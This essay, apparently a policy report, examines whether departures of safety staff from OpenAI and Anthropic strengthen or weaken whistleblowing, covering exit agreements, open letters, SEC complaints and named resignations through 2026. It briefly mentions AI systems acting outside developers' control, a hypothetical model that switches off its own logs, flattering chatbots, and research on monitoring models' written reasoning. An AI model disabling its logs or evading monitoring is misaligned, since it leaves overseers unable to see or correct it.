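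Critics of staying also worry that a safety team can make a reckless company look responsible. Larch might reassure a legislator by mentioning that it employs Ana, without saying that it overrules her. Her presence would then weaken outside pressure on the company even as she argued for caution inside it. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the legislator would have done if Larch had employed no safety staff.

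Staying can also make people guarded in public. Employees usually need the company's permission to give interviews, and may expect to lose it if they keep saying that the whole industry should stop. Some safety researchers regard this as ordinary professional restraint and think a blunt internal memo does more good than a blunt podcast. Their critics reply that the public then hears calm experts and assumes the risks are under control. This restraint mainly weakens public warnings, since a researcher who is guarded on a podcast can still tell the board everything. But someone used to choosing words for the company's sake may find that hard.

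Whether departures do better depends partly on how many of the people who leave speak out. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, the participant who had talked to many of them said most had not directly criticised their former companies. They had left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another participant recalled about six people who had sharply criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Both accounts can be true, since people who leave quietly are easy to overlook. Quiet departures are the clearest case of thinning, because the company loses an advocate and the public learns nothing. OpenAI's exit agreements may have contributed to the silence.

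However, the loss may be smaller than it looks if some of the people who leave were not reporting much anyway. One former OpenAI employee wrote in the same discussion that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but its safety policies were not. If security had been the reason, the employee would have tried harder to find out what protections OpenAI had and would have raised specific objections before leaving. So a worried and well-informed person can leave without having filed the reports that count as lost under the thinning hypothesis.

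### How much power staff had in 2026

Some of the people who remained at AI companies after the exits were still discontented in 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of leading researchers who challenged their executives, shaped company policy and complicated negotiations with Washington.

Top AI researchers had power mostly because they were scarce. Competition for them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Companies also offered favourable vesting schedules, the timetables on which staff come to own their shares, and let researchers say more or less what they liked on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers. The possibility that they might leave gave these researchers influence, and in 2026 some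 of them were using it to argue for caution.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages about the company's politics. If someone shared those messages without permission, that was a leak, though about politics rather than a model's safety. Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state legislators instead of resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits.

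People tend to overstate their own influence, and OpenAI told Curi that the rapid advance of its technology ultimately drove its policy positions. Sources close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents. But a critic of the researchers, a source close to the Trump administration, also thought they were powerful, and complained to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI, which was no longer leading on policy.

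These successes were about political donations and legislation, not model releases. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that a few committed employees can influence what a company builds, but that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model they thought too risky. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the company's leaders control that money.

In November 2026, many employees still doubted that their leaders were listening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some thought training of new models should stop. Staff with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit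 first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

Two years after the OpenAI exits, many staff were worried, and some were talking to reporters. More than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter on automated AI development. In September, a safety researcher at OpenAI spoke publicly about how to prevent more incidents of AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Forlini (2026) reports in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* that the researcher thinks cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers need to overcome a wide divide.

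This evidence counts against the idea that a wave of exits leaves a company with nobody willing to object, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. Models had become far more capable since 2024, and the incidents of 2026 gave people new reasons to worry, so reporting could have risen even if the earlier exits had made staff less likely to speak up. Measuring the loss would require knowing how much more the staff of 2026 would have said if the people who left had stayed.

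Not everyone had as much power as the researchers. Curi was describing some of the most sought-after scientists in the world, and a rival would hire many of them immediately. A company may find it easier to replace a tester like Ana, so her threat to leave might worry it much less, even if she knows more about failed safety tests than the researchers do.

Even the most sought-after researchers may soon lose this power. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes CNN's interviews with staff who feared that their leverage would shrink as AI became better at improving itself. A researcher who had recently left a leading company expected models to do many employees' jobs equally well. Companies would then have less to fear from a resignation. They might also need fewer people working with their most advanced systems, so each departure could remove a larger share of the possible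 witnesses. Mills reports that staff were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make outsiders depend even more on employees for information.

### Whether new hires replaced the leavers

OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it replaced the people who left in 2024 with equally informed and worried staff, so the only evidence is from individual cases.

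OpenAI filled the most senior posts quickly, with mixed results. Schulman lasted about three months as head of alignment research. Sutskever's old post of chief scientist, however, was still held by someone willing to argue for restraint. Mills reports that in 2026 Altman promoted a proposal by the chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. But publicly proposing something the chief executive supports is much easier than sending the board a secret memo accusing him of lying.

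Brookings notes that researchers have a say in hiring and can resist the temptation at some AI companies to take on only "true believers", who would be less critical. If the most critical researchers leave, they lose that say, and the companies could then hire fewer people like them. OpenAI nevertheless hired at least two researchers after 2024 who had worked on oversight of AI elsewhere. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper on catching dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write down. At the time, Korbak was at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Both later joined OpenAI's safety staff, and both were among the three researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026.

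## What leavers are free to say, and what they have disclosed

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, outsiders spent several days guessing why, because hardly any former employees would talk. Many had signed exit agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company, and breaking the agreement could cost them shares worth millions of dollars.

### What a contract can forbid

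A *confidentiality agreement*, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids revealing non-public information. Employees usually sign one when they join a company, and it still applies after they leave. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing confidential. Companies often include one in a severance agreement, which pays a departing employee extra money for giving up legal claims.

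If Ana leaves Larch, her confidentiality agreement forbids her to give a reporter the six logs, but she may still post that Larch is reckless. A non-disparagement clause would forbid the post as well. So a company that drops its non-disparagement clauses allows more public warnings, but not more external disclosures. Some laws override both restrictions when a person reports certain matters to the authorities.

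A company can use equity to enforce these promises without going to court. Start-ups pay their staff partly in shares, which *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years. Holders can't sell shares in a private company on a stock market, so they often have to wait for a *tender offer*, when the company lets them sell. The company can put pressure on a leaver by threatening to cancel the shares or to exclude the person from every sale.

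Lioness, a firm that helps workers decide whether to take a story to the media, wrote in Fortune (2023) that signed non-disparagement clauses significantly deter people from speaking out. Its evidence comes from people who at least considered speaking, so it leaves out any who signed and never contacted anyone.

In the earlier calculation for Larch, Ana had a 30% chance of disclosing something in the year after she left, compared with 2% for each colleague. If the threat of losing her shares cut her chance to 1%, her departure would slightly reduce the expected number of external disclosures, even if her colleagues behaved as before.

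### OpenAI's exit documents

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He confirmed publicly that by refusing he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum. He was therefore free to explain that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May, Piper (2024) described the agreement that Kokotajlo had refused to sign. It contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms, and signers would breach it even by admitting that it existed. Leavers who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical had no complaints or had signed it.

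OpenAI told Piper after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

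Former employees then gave Piper more documents, and Vox published several of them on 22 May. One termination letter, which Kwon had signed, required leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested shares. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero and to choose who could take part in tender offers. Altman may not have read every clause, but his signature made his account harder to accept.

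The documents also showed how OpenAI had got most people to sign. In two cases Piper reviewed, the leaver had seven days to decide. When one of them asked for another week to go through the papers, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee held out and sought a lawyer's advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers, which replaced the threat to cancel his shares with a warning that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept his shares but might have had no way to sell them, and Altman's statement that the company had never taken back anyone's equity would still have been true. Piper asked four specialists in employment and labour law about OpenAI's conduct. One, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take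 back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI apologised and promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, but Quartz reported an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Senior staff may have been more likely to negotiate such agreements, so the exception could cover some of the people who know most. Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let people who refused to sign, or who criticised it, take part in share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

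*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which tried to work out whom the agreements had silenced, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. It found only five who had publicly reported their release. That is a poor guide to how many OpenAI released, since most people would have no reason to announce it. Gizmodo cited a Bloomberg report that the company was releasing the majority. The list also named former OpenAI staff who had gone on to oversee AI elsewhere, including Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung at its British counterpart. If they had signed, they had promised never to criticise OpenAI, even though their new jobs included judging its models.

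The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreement is the clearest evidence from 2024 that departures can strengthen whistleblowing. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign drew attention to the agreement, other leavers supplied the documents, and someone gave Vox a copy of Kwon's message to staff within days. OpenAI changed its terms less than a week after the first story. But the disclosures were about employment contracts and gave the public no new information about what OpenAI's models could do or how the company tested them.

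### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

Of the five current employees among the thirteen signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four worked at OpenAI and stayed anonymous. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave their names, while the other two stayed anonymous even though the company had promised to lift its non-disparagement terms. This pattern fits the idea that leaving makes it easier to speak under one's own name, but it is weak evidence because the group is small and includes only people who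 chose to sign.

Hilton and colleagues asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk or punishing it by interfering with vested equity. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted companies to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They argued that employees should remain free to go straight to the public where no adequate anonymous process existed.

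A sceptical reader could object that the letter contains almost nothing to check. It lists dangers that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged, from misinformation to human extinction, but names no incident, failed test or decision by a particular company. The signatories warned the public and requested rights, but disclosed no new facts. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. That explains the lack of detail, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the signatories were holding back serious evidence or had little to add.

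### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the dispute over OpenAI's contracts reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported that whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint and then sent a seven-page letter. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators.

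SEC rules restrict agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, although the agency has no special responsibility for AI safety. The complainants could therefore show a possible breach of law without proving that any model was dangerous. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), they wanted the agency to investigate the old agreements and check whether OpenAI's efforts to fix them met the rules.

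Members of Congress took up the matter quickly. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that whistleblowers had given the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which shared it with the AP. Grassley said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on people's right to speak up. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. Whistleblower Network News describes a separate letter in which five lawmakers asked about the agreements and about employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model.

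The letter to the SEC was written on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, so the public doesn't know whether they had left OpenAI or still worked there, or whether the complaint resulted from departures. The complaint does show how a leaver's first disclosure can help other people, because Piper had already published the most important contracts.

### What the terms allow in 2026

Anthropic reviewed its agreements in the summer of 2024. A co-founder wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. Anthropic had begun removing them in June. It said it would not enforce the old terms against anyone raising safety concerns, and that people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had.

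The co-founder also said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee disputed this, writing that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. He had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months and accepted a cash payment, but later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Anthropic released him when he asked. The stakes were far lower than at OpenAI, because refusing to sign meant losing an extra payment rather than shares the person had already earned.

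In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a public framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave people free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The promise protects criticism but does not address confidential test results.

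OpenAI sets similar limits. It announced a revised policy on raising concerns in January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) stated that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, giving the technology's importance for US national security as a reason. In the policy itself, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they may report to outside authorities, including Congress, without first informing the company. It classes leaking to the media as misconduct, and also removing documents from the company's computer systems unless the law protects doing so.

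The rule on documents matters especially to leavers. Ana loses access to Larch's servers on her last day. After that, she can describe what she saw in the six logs but cannot prove it unless she copied them while she still worked there. Under rules like OpenAI's, copying them could be grounds for dismissal before she has disclosed anything, unless a law protected her.

OpenAI's policy against retaliation protects employees, contractors and others who work for the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires companies to protect them. Elsewhere, leavers have to rely on legislation and the wording of their own agreements. Anthropic's internal reporting system may be more open to leavers. An employee said in 2024 that its anonymous reporting link worked from outside the company, so people might be able to keep making internal reports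 after they leave.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside frontier AI companies, welcomed OpenAI's revised policy as the most comprehensive published policy of its kind. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policies. AIWI also cautions that an internal policy may give employees no rights they can enforce in court. A leaver is safer with a signed release from an old clause than with a general promise that the company can later rewrite.

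OpenAI and Anthropic have gone a long way towards meeting the "Right to Warn" letter's demand about criticism, but neither company promises in its policy to tolerate the public release of confidential information when internal processes fail. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as how they train their models, and Hilton and colleagues accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. However, a safety test can reveal both a danger and the methods behind a model, and the company usually decides first what is secret. The Information reports that several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that it could expose trade secrets.

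### What named leavers have made public

The table below lists the best-known statements by people who have left. The "document" column includes only internal company records, and a dash means there is no well-known example. Some entries are allegations that the company denies.

| Leaver | Warning | New fact or allegation | Document | Testimony or court filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around AGI | The exit terms put his equity at risk; Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 without a safety board's approval | – | Joined court brief, 2025 |
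| William Saunders, OpenAI | Signed the "Right to Warn" letter | Security gaps would have let engineers steal OpenAI's models | – | Senate testimony, 2024; joined court brief, 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Essays predicting very rapid progress and weak security | He had warned board members about OpenAI's security | – | – |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | No frontier company is ready for AGI | OpenAI was breaking up his team | – | – |
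| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Called the pace of AI development terrifying | Details of a 2021 problem with sexual content | – | Joined court brief, 2025 |
| Todor Markov, OpenAI | Called OpenAI's charter a smokescreen | Altman lied to staff about the exit terms | – | Declaration to a court, 2025 |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | – | Altman had misled colleagues | 52-page memo to directors | Deposition, 2025 |
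| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | – | – | – |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead to manipulation | – | – | – |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Companies are gambling with people's lives | What insiders expect of coming models | – | Invited to a New York City Council hearing |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | OpenAI might retreat from a safety commitment | OpenAI punished them for speaking up or working with outside researchers | – | – |

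Almost everyone in the table gave a warning, but only Sutskever's row contains an internal document, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. The former employees who gave Vox the exit papers aren't listed because they didn't give their names. This pattern fits the contracts, under which a leaver can criticise the company openly at fairly low legal risk but takes a much larger risk by attaching their name to a confidential record.

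A few of the new facts were specific enough for outsiders to investigate. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had used an early version of it. The disclosure came too late to affect the tests, which took place in 2022, but it gave outsiders evidence about whether the safety board worked.

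Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI had gone through long periods with serious security weaknesses. He said that he or hundreds of other engineers could have got past its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The public had no way to check this, though a regulator with the power to inspect OpenAI's systems could have. Two other accounts gave Saunders some support. Aschenbrenner said he had sent board members a security warning before OpenAI dismissed him, and the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Neither account shows whether the specific weaknesses Saunders described still existed when he testified.

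Adler's most concrete disclosure came in a New York Times essay in October 2025. He described how OpenAI's product safety team discovered in 2021 that people were using a customer's text-based game for sexual fantasies, some involving children. Parts of the story had been public for years, but his account was still useful because OpenAI was planning to allow erotic content again, and readers could compare its new assurances with its earlier experience.

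Outsiders learned much less from the February 2026 resignations. In a resignation letter posted on 9 February, Sharma wrote that humanity's wisdom must grow as fast as its power to affect the world (Business Today, 2026). Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning* lists the work he mentioned, which included defences against AI-assisted biological attacks and research on chatbots that flatter their users. He also wrote that people in fast-moving organisations found it hard to let their values govern what they did. That could be an important observation about Anthropic, but he didn't connect it to any particular decision that a journalist or legislator could investigate. He planned to study poetry, return to the UK and "become invisible", according to *AI safety leader says 'world is in peril'*. Unless he changes his mind, Anthropic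 will have lost an experienced safety researcher and the public will have learned little from his departure.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig left OpenAI on the Monday it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced models. Two days later, she published *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (Hitzig, 2026). She didn't object to all advertising, but she feared what OpenAI might do with an archive in which people had described their illnesses, relationships and beliefs (The Decoder, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*). The advertisements were already public, so her essay's main contribution was an informed argument about where they might lead. Regulators could use that argument to decide what to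 ask OpenAI, but it gave no evidence that the company had misused anyone's conversations.

A statement's reach has little to do with how much it discloses. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's letter (Fortune, 2026). Fortune attributed the difference mainly to the political climate, since more senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023. The exit documents drew far less interest than the risk of human extinction, but they forced OpenAI to change a policy within a week.

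The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 made a more specific allegation than Sharma or Hitzig. They told NPR that the company had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denied this. Records of what the three sent to outside researchers, and what permission they had, could settle part of the dispute.

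### How quickly a leaver's knowledge goes out of date

A leaver's knowledge of a company's practices can quickly go out of date if the company changes its models and safety rules every few months.

Fifteen days after Sharma announced his departure, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions by 26 May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Some of the later changes only clarified wording, but the February rewrite was substantial. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. In version 3.0 it separated what it planned to do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Someone who left in early February could tell a regulator whether Anthropic had followed the old policy, but would not have seen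 staff apply the new one.

The same policy commits Anthropic to publishing a new assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, with extra updates for some new models. If the company thinks an assessment needs replacing that often, a former employee's picture of the current risk is unlikely to stay reliable for much longer than that. No study has measured how fast leavers' knowledge loses its value, so the yearly halving in the earlier Larch example may be too slow for knowledge of test results.

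Suppose Ana resigns six weeks before Larch releases its model, then spends three months finding a lawyer and preparing a report to a state agency. By the time the agency reads it, the model has been in use for over a month and Larch may have started testing the next one. The agency can still investigate whether Larch broke its own safety policy, but it can no longer demand the second round of tests before release.

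Evidence about a company's conduct stays useful longer than evidence about its models. OpenAI's exit terms had been in place for about five years when Vox exposed them, and they still affected hundreds of people. Adler's account of 2021 was relevant to a decision OpenAI was making in 2025. A person who saw executives break a promise can remain a valuable witness for years, especially if the same executives are still in charge and making similar promises, but is much less useful for judging whether the next model is safe.

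### Leavers as go-betweens

A leaver who stays in touch with former colleagues can learn about things that happened after they left. Suppose a junior tester at Larch finds that the next model also switches off its logs. The tester is afraid to contact a journalist but trusts Ana, who already knows one and has no job at Larch to lose. Ana can pass the concern on without naming the tester. She can also recommend a lawyer, explain which details would identify the tester, or put the tester in touch with others who have noticed the same thing.

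This makes the leaver's departure useful to people who stay, and it could increase external disclosures even if Ana's own knowledge is out of date. The tester still takes a risk, because Ana no longer works for Larch and giving her the test result without permission is already a leak. Larch might trace it through messages or from the small number of people who had seen the result. The information is also less useful secondhand, because a reporter who hears about the logs from Ana has to trust her account of what the tester saw, unless the tester is willing to confirm it.

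The "Right to Warn" letter is a public example of this arrangement. Four people still at OpenAI could sign it anonymously while Kokotajlo, Saunders and other former colleagues signed by name. The anonymous signatories needed someone to take questions from the press and convince readers that the group was real. The leavers passed on a general concern but no confidential facts from the people who had stayed.

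Kokotajlo may have had more specific information that August, when he estimated how many of OpenAI's AGI safety staff remained. Some of it must have come from other people, though not necessarily from anyone still at the company.

Lawyers can protect people better than a former colleague can, because they owe their clients confidentiality. In their letter, the SEC complainants withheld even how many of them there were, and they passed a copy to a senator's office, which could question OpenAI publicly. Their case shows that this route works for anonymous insiders, but nobody has said publicly who introduced whom, so it doesn't show that any leaver acted as a go-between.

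In April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked a federal judge to let twelve former OpenAI employees submit an *amicus brief* in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to restructure. Such a brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that they accused the company of abandoning the nonprofit mission that had attracted them.

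Markov added his own three-page declaration. He wrote that Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit terms, and that OpenAI had used its charter to attract and keep idealistic staff. The papers with Altman's signature support part of this, but a judge would need more evidence to decide what Altman knew when he spoke to staff. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman, and said that its nonprofit would remain.

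The court could learn from the brief what OpenAI had told employees when they joined and while they worked there. Current employees would have found it much harder to sign, because signing would have meant publicly supporting one side in a lawsuit against their employer. But the brief presents the twelve leavers' own case, and Goldman's report does not indicate that current staff contributed to it.

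Journalists and campaign groups can also collect what leavers have said and keep it in public view for longer. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", for which two nonprofit watchdogs combined legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts of the company's leadership and safety culture. Such a collection lets a legislator see a pattern that no single resignation would reveal. It can also make the evidence look broader than it is, because several articles may rely on the same few people's accounts. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, for example, all signed both the 2024 letter and the 2025 brief, so adding the two lists together would count them twice.

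## What colleagues did after the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a larger public response from colleagues than any earlier departure over AI safety. Within hours, two Anthropic employees endorsed parts of his warning under their own names, and dozens of others across the industry followed. It is hard to say how much of this the resignation caused, because many AI company employees had been alarmed since July.

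### How one exit can prompt others to speak

People who worry privately may not know how many of their colleagues share their concerns. At Larch, every tester might think cancelling the second round of tests was a mistake, but keep quiet because nobody else seems bothered. If Ana resigns and gives the cancelled tests as her reason, the others learn that at least one well-informed person agreed with them.

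A public exit can also make speaking up less risky for the next person. The second person to criticise Larch attracts less notice than the first, and Larch would find it harder to punish ten critics than one. But Ana's example is only partly reassuring, because Larch can't dismiss someone who has already left. It would be better evidence that speaking up is safe if a colleague did so and still had a job a month later.

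A well-publicised resignation also attracts reporters and legislators, who look for more people to talk to. A tester who would never have contacted a journalist might answer one who calls. But if Ana has already said publicly what a colleague was planning to say, the colleague may see no need to take the risk.

A small difference in one person's willingness to speak can determine whether many colleagues speak out after a resignation or none do. Suppose five worried testers remain at Larch, and they will speak publicly only after one, two, three, four and five other people have, respectively. While Ana stays and says nothing, they all stay silent. Once she leaves and speaks, the first tester speaks too, then the second, until all five have spoken. But if the first tester had needed two people instead of one, none of them would have spoken. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind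 of model in 1978. If people behave this way, silence after a resignation is weak evidence that the remaining staff are content.

### What Coxon said and gave up

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He added that senior people in the industry toned down their fears when speaking to the press.

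Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this technology. He said he was leaving the industry, and he publicly asked other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

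*The AI safety vibe shift* (Nolan and Newton, 2026) dates Coxon's post to a Monday, but it appeared at 8:04 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 8 September, according to the post's ID, in which X encodes the time of posting.

The published view counts also differ, mostly because reporters looked on different days. The post had about 115 million views by Wednesday evening, 159 million when Newton wrote on Thursday, and more than 170 million ten days after it appeared, according to Slashdot. X counts views rather than people, so AP's statement that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight probably overstates the audience.

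Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any equity vested. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI.

The post contained hardly any new facts. Coxon described no failed test, unreported incident or broken promise, and attached no document. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure. In *Gambling with our lives*, CNN's Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman called the claims "not new" and pointed out that Anthropic's own founders had left OpenAI over safety concerns.

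The closest thing to a disclosure was Coxon's statement that senior people privately expressed more fear than they admitted to the press. Outsiders could not easily have learned that, but he named nobody and gave no examples. The general level of worry was already fairly well known. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad.

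A week later, Coxon wrote that Anthropic had largely started the race towards AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. He disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to racing. That question is important, but working on pretraining gives a person no special knowledge of the answer.

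### What current employees said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 80 minutes after Coxon posted, judging by the ID numbers of the two posts. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

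Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, posted about five hours after Hubinger and said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The next day Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that staff were frightened and that this was not clever marketing.

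Outside Anthropic, Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official, also expressed serious concern that week. Neither worked at a frontier company at the time, so their statements are not evidence of whether employees who stayed had become bolder. The same is true of Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who later testified alongside Coxon.

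Other employees spoke to reporters anonymously. One told CNN that fear of what AI could do to humanity kept them up at night. New York Times reporters Isaac and Conger (2026) describe how the resignation led people across the industry to discuss AI's possible risks. They reportedly saw an internal Anthropic chat and interviewed about a dozen employees for the article, which a Brazilian outlet titled *Apocalipse da IA*.

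The table sorts these responses by the kind of speech involved.

| Who | What they did | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Endorsed Coxon's claim and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Public warning, with some information about the company |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Said that senior staff were more worried than junior staff | Public warning, with some information about colleagues |
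| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Said that staff were sincerely frightened | Public warning |
| Julie Steele, OpenAI | Called for the industry to slow down | Public warning |
| Unnamed employee who spoke to CNN | Described personal fears | Anonymous opinion; not a leak unless it included non-public facts |
| Anthropic staff in the internal chat | Discussed the resignation or its subject with colleagues | Internal advocacy, if they argued for safer decisions |
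| Whoever showed the chat to reporters | Passed on internal messages | Leak, if Anthropic had not allowed it |

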